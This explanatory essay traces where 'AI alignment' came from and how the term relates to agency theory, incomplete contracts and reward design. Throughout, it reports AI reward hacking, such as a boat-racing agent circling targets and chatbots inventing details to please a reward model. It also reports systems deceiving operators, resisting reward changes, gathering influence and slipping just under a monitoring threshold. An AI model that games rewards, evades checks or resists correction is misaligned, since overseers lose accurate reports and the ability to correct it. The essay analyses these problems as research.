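Suppose ten people drive to the same town every morning. Each driver on Road A adds 10 minutes to the trip for everyone on it, so if three people use it, each spends 30 minutes. Road B always takes 60 minutes.

| Drivers on A | Minutes each of them spends | Total minutes for all ten drivers | Minutes the last driver on A adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 520 | 30 |
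| 3 | 30 | 510 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 520 | 70 |
| 5 | 50 | 550 | 90 |
| 6 | 60 | 600 | 110 |

A driver who cares only about her own trip will take A if it gets her there in less than an hour. The sixth driver spends 60 minutes either way, so five or six drivers end up on A, and the ten drivers' trips total 550 or 600 minutes. With six on A, they do no better than if A were closed. The lowest possible total is 510 minutes, with three drivers on A.

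Each driver's score is now the number of minutes she adds to the total, compared with staying at home while everyone else drives as before. A driver on B adds 60. The third driver on A adds 50, which is her own 30 minutes plus 10 for each of the two people she slows down. A fourth would add 70, so she prefers B, and exactly three people take A.

Tumer and Wolpert wanted a formal definition of "aligned" but found it hard to write one. Private utilities can add up to the world utility without being aligned. The selfish drivers' travel times, for example, add up to the total, yet the drivers still waste at least 40 minutes between them every morning.

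The definition they settled on is a property they call being "factored". Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, write it as an inequality. Let *z* be everything that happens in the system, *G*(*z*) the world utility, and *g*(*z*) one program's private utility. The system is factored if, for every program,

*g*(*z*) ≥ *g*(*z*′) if and only if *G*(*z*) ≥ *G*(*z*′),

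whenever *z* and *z*′ differ only because of a change to that one program. A program in a factored system can raise its own score only by raising the world utility. The selfish drivers fail this test. If four people are on A and a fifth joins them from B, she saves herself 10 minutes but raises the total from 520 to 550.

The score that worked for the drivers has a general form:

*W*(*z*) = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₀),

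where *z*₀ is the same as *z* except that the program and everything it affects have been set to zero. Wolpert and colleagues call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Nothing the program does can change *G*(*z*₀), which leaves out everything the program affects. So *W* rises exactly when *G* does, and the system is factored. This doesn't guarantee the best possible result, since the programs may reach a point where none of them can improve matters alone but several could by changing together.

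The wonderful life utility closely resembles the Clarke-Groves tax, under which Ann paid for the loss her report caused her neighbours. The third driver on A delays the other two by a total of 20 minutes, and a toll she disliked as much as losing 20 minutes would lead her to the same choice as the wonderful life utility.

To calculate Ann's tax, the neighbours have to work out what they would have decided without her. But the wonderful life utility holds the other programs' behaviour fixed, so nobody has to work out how they would have responded if one were absent.

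### A very crowded bar

A simpler way to make a system factored is to give every program the world utility as its own score. Wolpert and colleagues compared this with the wonderful life utility in a simulation of 168 programs that each choose one night a week to go to a bar. A night when *y* programs come is worth *y* × e^(−*y*/6), which is 2.2 when six come and 0.4 when 24 do. The world utility is the sum of the values of all the nights.

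| Each program's score | Average value of a week in a typical run |
|---|---|
| An equal share of the value of the night it chose | 3.25 |
| The value of the whole week | 6.01 |
| Its own effect on the value of the week | 13.05 |

These figures are from around the 2,000th week. Programs that received an equal share of their night's value spread evenly across the nights, and every night was too crowded. Programs scored on the whole week eventually found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as programs scored on their own effect. The value of the week depends on what all 168 programs do, so it is a poor guide to whether any one program's choice helped. Subtracting *G*(*z*₀) removes most of the noise from the other programs' choices.

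The best arrangement put six programs in the bar on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. An economist designing rules for people would have to ask why 132 of them kept coming to a crowded bar. Wolpert and colleagues did not have to, because a crowd is bad for a program only if someone has written its score to penalize crowds.

The method also worked on networks. In Tumer and Wolpert's simulations, the cost of routing packets was up to 32% higher when each router chose the quickest path than when the routers learned from the new scores, even though the learning routers had only rough estimates of the costs.

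### What the NASA researchers took from economics

Wolpert and Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) surveys the fields that might help with their problem and gives economics a good deal of space. It summarizes two economic theories, general equilibrium theory, which explains how prices can match supply and demand in every market at once, and mechanism design, which it illustrates mainly with auctions. It does not summarize agency theory.

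Other computer scientists had already built markets in which programs traded. Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater controlled the temperature of a building by having each room's controller bid for warm or cool air. Wolpert and Tumer objected that a market may not serve the designer's goal. Trade tends to produce an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, but there are usually infinitely many such outcomes, and the market won't necessarily reach the one with the highest world utility.

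Wolpert and Tumer also thought they had an advantage over economists. Antitrust law has to change the behaviour of people who already want things, whereas a program's designer controls all of its "psychology". They concluded that they did not need incentive-compatible mechanisms such as auctions to get honest answers. A bidder may hide what a painting is worth to her, but a program's designer wrote its private utility and so already knows it.

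So the NASA researchers knew mechanism design and said where they departed from it, but their use of the word "aligned" looks much more casual. Tumer and Wolpert put it in quotation marks when they first use it, and they call it an intuitive notion that needs a formal definition. Their technical term is "factored". This suggests that they expected engineers to already understand "aligned" as an ordinary word.

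Little evidence suggests that AI safety researchers took the word from this work. The research agenda that defined "aligned" for many of them in 2014 cites no source for the term, and the people who later explained how they came to use it did not mention Wolpert or Tumer.

### A goldfish on the back seat

*User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002), a lesser-known paper written for a symposium on safe learning agents, used the phrase "value alignment" 12 years before Stuart Russell did. Its abstract begins with the principal-agent problem from economics, which agency theory studies. In the paper's version, the principal is a person using a machine and the agent is the machine, which perceives the world differently from its user.

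The following year, Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, described how the method works. Suppose a self-driving car has a passenger with a goldfish bowl on the back seat. The car can't sense the bowl, but it can sense its own lane changes. If one lane change in ten tips the bowl over, and the passenger would pay $50 to prevent that, the car's reward function should subtract $5 for every lane change. (A reward function is the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training.)

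The designers must first ensure that the machine can affect the user's welfare only through things that its reward function also depends on. Shapiro and Gervasio call this structural value alignment. The designers then set the reward for each situation the machine can perceive equal to the value the user would expect to get from it. The machine will then always choose the action the user prefers, which Shapiro and Gervasio call functional value alignment. Shapiro proved in 2001 that designers can always achieve both, although they may have to ask the user to judge an enormous number of situations.

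Shapiro's simulated cars included a "goldfish driver", whose reward function penalized speeding up, slowing down and changing lanes. After training, it cut in front of faster cars less often than the other drivers did. An economist would call the user the principal, but the user doesn't pay this agent or bargain with it. Instead, the designers set its goals through the reward function.

This is the closest link between agency theory and the phrase, but few people seem to have read the paper. According to a reply in the forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, other works had cited it only 18 times. The same reply says Russell may have got the phrase from the paper, "or not".

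### Three publications from 2014

In July 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI systems far more capable than people. Its ninth chapter begins with two principal-agent problems, described in *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary from that December. In the first, a project's sponsor wants the employees working on it to do what the sponsor wants. In the second, the developers want the AI system to do what they want. Economists had studied the first problem for decades, and Bostrom presented the second as new.

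Bostrom thought a very capable AI system could not be trusted the way an employer comes to trust a new employee, by watching how she behaves and giving her more responsibility as she proves reliable, because the system might behave well only while it was weak. He divided the alternatives into limiting what the system can do and choosing its goals. He counted "incentive methods" among the limits. These arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest, for example by rewarding it.

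Incentive methods follow the same logic as commission or executive stock. Choosing a system's goals became central to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Economists had mostly left the human equivalent, shaping people's goals, to parents and professional schools. Bostrom used a framework from agency theory, but he called the whole subject "the control problem".

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, used a different name, "value alignment", in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay on the website Edge dated 14 November 2014. He argued that research on value alignment was well worth pursuing, and suggested that a machine might learn what people value by watching what they do. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee can infer that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, and should act on this without coming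 to want coffee itself. Russell notes that the technique is related to a statistical method in economics for inferring how people make decisions, which is separate from the theory of incentives.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) quotes a 2014 interview in which he went further, saying people would need to solve "the value alignment problem" even for relatively unintelligent systems.

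The remaining publication came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research organization in Berkeley. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or just "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They divide the problem into three challenges:

- building a system that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it
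- specifying goals that are beneficial
- making sure that the system lets its programmers correct their mistakes

The title could almost belong to a paper on executive pay, and Soares and Fallenstein also write about incentives. They argue that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily with more resources, including resources that people are using, so most goals would give it incentives to deceive or manipulate its operators. These incentives come from the system's goals rather than from payment. Soares and Fallenstein also write of humans as having interests and the system as having goals, whereas in discussions of executive pay both sides have interests, which a contract aligns.

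Soares and Fallenstein cite Bostrom's book for several of their arguments, but they give no source for "aligned".

### Who suggested the word to MIRI?

Before 2014, MIRI had mostly called its subject "Friendly AI", a term that confused people because it didn't mean what it seemed to. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, later recalled that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014. According to another account, based on a conversation with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "Friendly AI" and disliked Bostrom's "control problem"; Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it in public.

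Bensinger also checked drafts of MIRI's research agenda. They still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November.

| Date | Event | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Bostrom's book describes the two principal-agent problems | Published at the time |
| 23 October 2014 | MIRI's draft says "Friendly AI" | Bensinger's later report of the draft |
| 14 November 2014 | Russell's essay uses "value alignment" | Published at the time |
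| 20 November 2014 | MIRI's draft says "aligned AI" | Bensinger's later report of the draft |
| By 3 January 2015 | MIRI's agenda is online and defines "aligned" | Copy in a web archive |
| Some time in 2014 | Russell suggests the term to MIRI | Memory |

The dates of the drafts are better evidence than a remembered conversation, because Bensinger took them from documents. MIRI changed its wording in the same four weeks that Russell's essay appeared, so it probably did get the name from him, either in person or from the essay.

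But MIRI had used the word before it adopted the name. Bensinger found that its staff had written phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the drafts changed. Earlier MIRI papers had occasionally described AI as aligned with human values, as one wording among several. Russell's suggestion would have turned a phrase MIRI already used into the name of a problem.

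Someone who hosted Russell at an event asked him whether he had coined the name of the problem, and reported on a forum that he said he had not. The report is second-hand, and it's unclear whether he meant "value alignment" or "the alignment problem". His answer is compatible with Bensinger's account, since Russell could have suggested a term he had heard from someone else.

In an essay published by BBVA OpenMind, Russell illustrates a "failure of value alignment" with a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Russell treats this as the first description of the problem, but Wiener's warning refers to "purpose" and doesn't use the word "alignment".

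### An email and a rocket

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a blog called AI Control. In an email thread, Bensinger suggested that he replace "control" with "alignment". Christiano recalls that Bensinger explained the new name using agency theory, saying it referred to Bostrom's second principal-agent problem, the one between developers and the AI systems they build.

If Christiano remembers correctly, at least one person at MIRI connected the term with economics early on. But the email was about what the term should cover. It explained the word by reference to Bostrom's problem, which doesn't show that the word came from Bostrom. His book used a different name for the subject, which MIRI and Russell reportedly wanted to avoid.

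Christiano also recalls that people chose the name to suggest pointing an AI system in a direction. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry that Yudkowsky wrote for an online reference site, gives the same explanation, comparing an AI system to a rocket that someone has to point the right way after building it. The entry objects to "control problem" because the term makes the relationship sound adversarial, as if the rocket were already heading in a bad direction and people had to wrestle with it. It objects to "AI safety" because pointing the system in the right direction should be part of building it, just as engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down.

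The entry has no reliable date. Yudkowsky probably wrote it in 2015, and it certainly existed by January 2017. Either way, he was explaining a name that MIRI had already adopted, and he credits Russell with "value alignment problem". The rocket analogy is good evidence of why he liked the word, but weak evidence of where it came from. It also fits agency theory poorly, because a rocket has no aims of its own to reconcile with the crew's.

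### Borrowed or just ordinary English?

The evidence that AI researchers borrowed "aligned" directly from economics consists of Bostrom's two problems, Christiano's email, the 2002 paper and the similarity between MIRI's title and the language of executive pay. It shows that people working on AI knew about the principal-agent problem and sometimes discussed alignment in its terms, but not that Russell or MIRI got the word from an economist. A letter, lecture or footnote from before November 2014 in which Russell cites agency theory as his source for the word would make borrowing much more likely.

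Russell certainly knew ideas of this kind. Some of his early slides have the heading "Value alignment", and under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning he lists the aim of learning a reward function "whose Nash equilibria optimize the payoff for humans". Myerson's seller and buyer reached equilibria of this kind. Arranging rewards so that an agent serves someone else's goal is very close to mechanism design, and to what the NASA researchers were doing in 1999. But many AI researchers learn game theory, so Russell's knowledge of it doesn't show who first called the goal "alignment".

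The word was also common in other fields by then. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* responds to a reader who thought the AI usage came from Yudkowsky or people around him. The post agrees, but cites an almost exactly parallel usage in sociology, in a 1976 paper by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt called "Aligning actions". People also align wheels, text and political parties. An educated English speaker in 2014 who wanted a word for making a machine's goals match human ones could have thought of "align" without drawing on any theory.

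The use of "aligned" for AI systems most likely came from the word's ordinary meaning. That would explain the quotation marks in 1999, MIRI's scattered uses of the word before November 2014, and why MIRI's agenda cites no source for it. It would also not be surprising, then, that several groups used the word for AI years apart, apparently without knowing about one another.

Economics may still have helped indirectly. Consultants, journalists and company directors had been writing about aligned interests for years before 2014, and Jensen himself used the phrase in 2005. If readers had got used to the idea that one party's goals could be aligned with another's, agency theory and the boom in executive stock were probably part of the reason. The people involved needn't have noticed this influence, so it can't be confirmed or ruled out from their documents and memories.

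### From a phrase to the name of a field

"Alignment" did not immediately become the usual term. In January 2015, Russell drafted an open letter calling for AI systems that were "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. That April, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) introduced him as wanting machines to "remain aligned with human values".

The forum reply that mentions the 2002 paper also traces how the term spread. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Christiano was using it by 2016 and later renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment. In April 2018 Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, started a newsletter on AI alignment, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened that July. Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment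 Problem* came out that October. By then companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were using the term too.

Russell never used the term consistently. He later wrote of "provably beneficial AI" and then of "the problem of control", returning to a word he and MIRI had reportedly disliked. According to the reply, almost everyone who now speaks of AI alignment got the term at least partly through MIRI.

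As more people used the term, they disagreed about what it covered. Arbital's definition of AI alignment covered the whole task of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the world. Christiano objected that almost anyone working on AI could say they were doing that, including people who were only making it more capable. He wanted the term to cover only whether an AI system is trying to do what its developers want. His version is much closer to agency theory, which concerns whether one party acts for another, while Arbital's is closer to mechanism design, in which the designer judges the outcome.

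Some writers now explicitly connect AI alignment with economics. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the principal-agent framework to argue that nobody can say in the abstract whether an AI system is aligned. One has to ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. An economist would ask the same questions about an executive's contract, starting with who the principal is.

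## What did AI researchers take from economics besides the word?

Two years after Russell and MIRI began writing about aligned AI, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley tied the problem to agency theory. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) cites Kerr's essay on misplaced rewards and Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper as studies of the same problem in people. It also notes that an employee has desires of her own, so her employer has to pay her to serve his, whereas a robot has only the objective that someone programs into it. If its designers could write down the right reward function, they could install it. On this view, misalignment in AI comes entirely from the designers' inability to tell the machine what people want.

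Designers can easily get a reward wrong. A vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up, much as the mechanics at Sears did well by selling repairs that cars didn't need.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore suggest not giving the robot a fixed purpose at all. They describe a game between a human and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world *s* and choose their actions, *a*₁ for the human and *a*₂ for the robot. Both then receive the same payoff,

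*R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂; *θ*),

where *θ* describes what the human wants. She knows *θ* and the robot doesn't, so the robot has to infer it from what she does.

In one example from AI research, a woman wants paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51 cents, and a robot knows only that the two values add up to $1. She makes two items by hand while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

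| What she makes | Its value | What the robot then makes | Its value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| One of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would infer that she much prefers staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up two cents but shows the robot that she values the two items almost equally, and its work is then worth $4.10 more to her. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 45 and 55 cents.

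Bidders in an auction may gain by hiding their private information, but in this game the human principal has the private information and gains by revealing it, because the robot's payoff is the same as hers. The model therefore keeps the economists' account of the problem but doesn't need incentive pay, their main solution. It also assumes that someone can build a robot that pursues the human's payoff and correctly interprets what she does.

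### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, then made a closer comparison. Their 2018 paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treats a reward function as a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game and didn't expect what happened, which was that the system circled the targets collecting points and never finished the race.

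Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts have gaps and match each one with a reason why reward functions do.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers don't foresee side effects |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court couldn't verify some terms | Nobody knows how to train a system on some goals |
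| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| A court will fill the gaps in a dispute | A third party will fill the gaps later |
| One side gains by leaving a gap | Designers hide information from the system on purpose, or a future system might act to protect its current reward |

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so AI designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

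According to the 2016 account, however, AI systems don't bring their own wants to a job the way people do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this difficulty themselves and reply that a system's behaviour depends on the reward function its designers wrote, not the one they meant to write. Once training begins, any gap between the two works like a conflict of interest, because the system does what scores well even when that leaves people worse off.

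This reply justifies using economists' models to predict what such a system will do. It is less helpful about remedies, because a designer who notices the gap can change the reward function, whereas an employer can't remove an employee's dislike of hard work. Korinek and Balwit (*Aligned with Whom?*, 2022) think even this is a difference of degree, because programmers often have to work around software they can't change, and parents and military leaders do try to change what people want.

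Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to reward a measurable task only weakly when other important tasks can't be measured. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward speed, but they struggle to reward letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for speed could overwhelm whatever unreliable signal they have for courtesy.

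The advice needs some adapting for AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher works 40 hours a week without a bonus, so a school can drop the bonus and the teacher will still work. A system that learns only from rewards learns nothing without them, and multiplying all its rewards by ten doesn't change which behaviour scores best. So designers can only weaken one reward relative to another, or relative to something else that shapes the system.

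Another remedy for an incomplete contract is to sell the firm to the agent, much as a farm tenant pays a fixed rent and keeps the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the equivalent for AI is to give the system the true human utility function. As a step toward that, they suggest adding wider consequences to narrow rewards. When Google's software tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas, a score for overall accuracy might hardly have changed, but the error offended people and could have driven away users, advertisers and staff. A reward that counted those losses would have penalized the error more.

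But unlike the tenant's crop, a robot's reward doesn't exist until someone writes it. Selling the firm to an AI system therefore assumes that designers have already worked out how to state what people want. Adding advertising revenue to the reward only brings it closer to what the company wants.

### The robot and the vase

The main argument of the 2018 paper comes more from contract law than from economics. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Someone later puts a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A woman hired to carry boxes and paid per box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either.

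She does so because her contract has implied terms. Her employer could charge her for the vase or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts, customs and her conscience fill the gaps in the contract.

A rule against disturbing anything wouldn't give the robot the same judgment. If the boxes hold medical equipment for dying patients, it should knock the vase over. If the patients believe the vase is sacred, perhaps it shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want robots that can predict which actions the people around them would condemn and count that against taking them.

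Hadfield and others later applied the argument to the language models behind chatbots. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) describe a user's prompt as a proposed contract, which the model accepts or rejects. The comparison is strained here, because "rejecting" the contract only means failing to produce what the user asked for. The paper's practical point is better. Language models absorb a lot about human norms from their training text, but a model may still recommend a bar to someone in a place that prohibits alcohol. The woman carrying boxes knows that breaking vases is wrong and also loses something if she breaks one, whereas a model may have learned the norm without being trained to give it any weight.

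Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper is more speculative about future systems that might resist having their rewards changed. It borrows an idea from the economist Michael Spence, who showed in 1973 that employers can identify able applicants by rewarding a qualification that less able people find harder to get. Asking for human approval might work in the same way. People would overrule a misaligned system more often, so it would lose more by asking, and willingness to ask could therefore be a sign of alignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a system could get around this test by asking often about matters where it expects people to agree and never about the others.

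### Would smarter agents take more?

Agency theory also became evidence in an argument about how dangerous AI might be. The argument was partly about agency rents, which are what an agent gains from a job beyond the minimum that would make it worthwhile. On commission, the furniture shop's salesperson was left with $640 a week after allowing for the trouble of working hard. If the best job she could get elsewhere was worth $600 to her, the other $40 was a rent. If equally good salespeople were competing for her job, the owner could cut her fixed pay from $400 to $360, which would eliminate the rent.

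Paul Christiano described a future in which AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Some AI systems would also come to seek influence for its own sake, and people would gradually lose control over where society was heading.

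The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a story about agency failure, and that the large literature on agency doesn't support it. If AI systems do twice as much for people, one might expect the rents and losses to double too, which would still leave people better off. Economists typically model agents as reasoning perfectly, and they find only modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse by picking cleverer ones.

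Christiano answered that those models assume a perfectly rational principal as well. The child may also have no real choice, because if the neighbouring kingdom gets much smarter advisers, the child has to rely more and more on advisers too and ends up unable to follow what they are doing.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the agency literature and spoke to economists to see what it implied. Despite a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones and slowly accumulate influence. The main harm would come from how they later used that influence. Agency theory measures how much an agent gains from a job but doesn't cover what the agent does with those gains.

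Carlier and Davidson also considered sudden accidents, in which an AI system does something disastrous that nobody had thought of. Standard models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out such accidents. A few models drop this assumption, but their conclusions follow almost directly from whichever surprise the economist puts in. Hanson objected that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that a simple model can still be useful, as the supply and demand model is.

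Hanson is right that the literature doesn't support predictions of a catastrophe. But models that assume a fully informed principal and courts that enforce every contract are weak evidence against a danger that arises when those assumptions fail. Rents might be lower with AI than with people, because anyone who can copy a program cheaply can create a competitor to it. Agency theory doesn't settle the question, and Carlier and Davidson thought new models of how much AI systems could gain would be more useful than the existing ones.

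### Whose interests?

An executive whose pay perfectly aligned her with shareholders could still pollute a river if doing so raised the share price. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about AI. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone the system affects.

In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarized. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cares about. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

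The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who didn't agree to them and aren't compensated. Economists have well-developed tools for these, such as the Clarke-Groves tax. But someone first has to decide what society wants, and Korinek and Balwit point out that Kenneth Arrow proved there is no generally satisfactory way to combine individual preferences into a complete social ranking. They use a partial ranking instead. If nearly everyone agrees that A is better than B and C, but people disagree about how B and C compare, a socially aligned system must not choose B or C over A, and alignment doesn't determine the choice between B and C.

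LaCroix treats the question of who the principal is as central to the alignment problem, and argues that a system can be misaligned in its objectives, in what people can find out about it, or in whose interests it serves. LaCroix calls the people who build, sell, regulate or use a system its shareholders, whether or not they own stock, and calls everyone it affects its stakeholders. Predictive policing software can fail in all three respects. It is meant to predict crime but is trained on arrest records, which partly reflect where the police already patrol. More patrols lead to more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction, and the people living in the heavily patrolled areas have the least power to correct it.

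LaCroix also argues that in economics, unequal information alone can cause a principal-agent problem. This stretches the usual theory, which also requires a conflict of interest. A salesperson who cares about the shop in the same way as its owner might still order the wrong sofas because she has misunderstood what he wants, but that is the problem in the paperclip game rather than moral hazard.

LaCroix agrees with the 2016 paper that an artificial agent has no values except the ones someone programmed. Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson disputed this in 2023. Developers now start from models already trained on huge amounts of text, and Phelps and Ranson argue that such a model, like an employee, can come with tendencies that conflict with its user's aims. They found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This is some evidence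 that artificial agents differ less from human ones than they seemed to in 2016, though it doesn't show that the models wanted anything for themselves.

### Testing the comparison with bonuses

If a reward function is like a bonus, the multitask model should predict how AI systems game their rewards. Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model formally in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their version, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, but its evaluators can measure only some of those qualities.

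Suppose an AI system has 100 units of effort to divide between accuracy and polish, which matter equally, but evaluators can measure only polish. Spending *e* units on either quality is worth √*e*, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The best split is 50 and 50, which is worth √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

Wang and Huang assume that the system gives each quality a weight somewhere between its true worth *w* and the reward *r* that the evaluation pays for it:

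*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluators measure it, and (1 − *λ*)*w* if they don't.

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. If *λ* is ½ and both *w* and *r* are 1, polish has a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of ½, so the system maximizes √*e*₁ + ½√*e*₂, where *e*₁ is its effort on polish and *e*₂ its effort on accuracy. It spends 80 units on polish and 20 on accuracy, and the true value falls to √80 + √20, or 13.4.

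They prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should, and that the overall result always falls short of the best one. They also claim, wrongly, that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true worth. If the evaluation rewarded polish at half its true worth, polish would still get 69 of the 100 units, because accuracy would be rewarded even less.

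Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as systems use more tools, since tools can also go wrong in combination. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, evaluators will check a shrinking share of what matters. This argument assumes each pair needs its own check, but a test of the finished work, such as whether a program gives the right output, can cover many pairs at once.

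Their paper is theoretical, but an experiment from October 2026 comes close to testing it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied a common way of training chatbots. Developers first build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to score higher. The reward model corresponds to the performance measure.

The researchers used small language models from two families, Qwen and Llama, as both chatbots and reward models. They trained each of the four combinations of chatbot and reward model three times. The two reward models were equally accurate, each picking the better of two answers about 80% of the time. The researchers measured true quality as the average score of two much larger reward models, which they checked against separate AI judges. Between 41% and 66% of the chatbots' gain in score was not matched by a gain in true quality.

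They also asked the chatbots 300 factual questions and 300 about studies, towns, laws and other things that don't exist. An honest chatbot would answer the second set by saying it can't verify these things.

| Chatbot | Reward model | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
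| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The multitask model predicts the main pattern. Neither reward model could check facts, and the share of correct answers fell in every combination. The chatbots did more of what raised their scores. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and chatbots trained on it invented more of them. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and chatbots trained on it mostly explained how to look the answer up.

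However, the Qwen chatbot trained on the Llama reward model was right on about 64% of the questions it answered, compared with 46% before training, so it probably skipped the harder ones rather than simply being careless about facts.

The economic model explains flattery less well. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored a chatbot about the same whether or not it agreed, although agreeing made the answer much worse. An employee rewarded this way would stop checking, but the chatbots agreed about as often after training as before, probably because they don't dislike work. People neglect unrewarded tasks partly to save effort, whereas nothing in the training pushed the chatbots to agree more or less often.

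The chatbots' true overall quality rose and then levelled off, whereas the teacher who spends all 50 hours on tested skills produces nothing of value. Baker's model fits this better, since a flawed measure in it can still bring some real improvement. But real and false gains grow in proportion in that model, and here the real gains came first. In one run, the share of the gain that was false rose from 7% after 50 steps of training to 39% after 600.

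Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the standard penalty in this kind of training for drifting too far from the original chatbot. The penalty works roughly like a weak bonus, because it limits how strongly training optimizes the chatbot for a flawed score. In a trial run with a looser penalty, true quality fell slightly after its peak, as the multitask model would predict.

The experiment also tested punishment. In Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters as much as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, because the expected fine is the same. The researchers checked a random share of one chatbot's answers against true quality and fined it for unearned reward. AI judges then compared its answers from before and after training, and preferred the later ones 66.6% of the time with no checks, 67.2% with rare heavy fines and 71.4% with frequent light ones.

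Probably the most important difference between trained systems and the agents in economic theory is that training changes a system only through the rewards and penalties it actually receives. An employee can read her contract and avoid a punishment she has never received. The harsh, rare punishment in Mirrlees's example works only because the agent can foresee it. A chatbot learns erratically from a few enormous penalties.

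When the researchers stopped checking answers at random and instead checked those above a known threshold of suspicion, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. The difference from random checks was small enough to be chance, but the pattern is similar to the one left by companies that narrowly beat their bonus goals.

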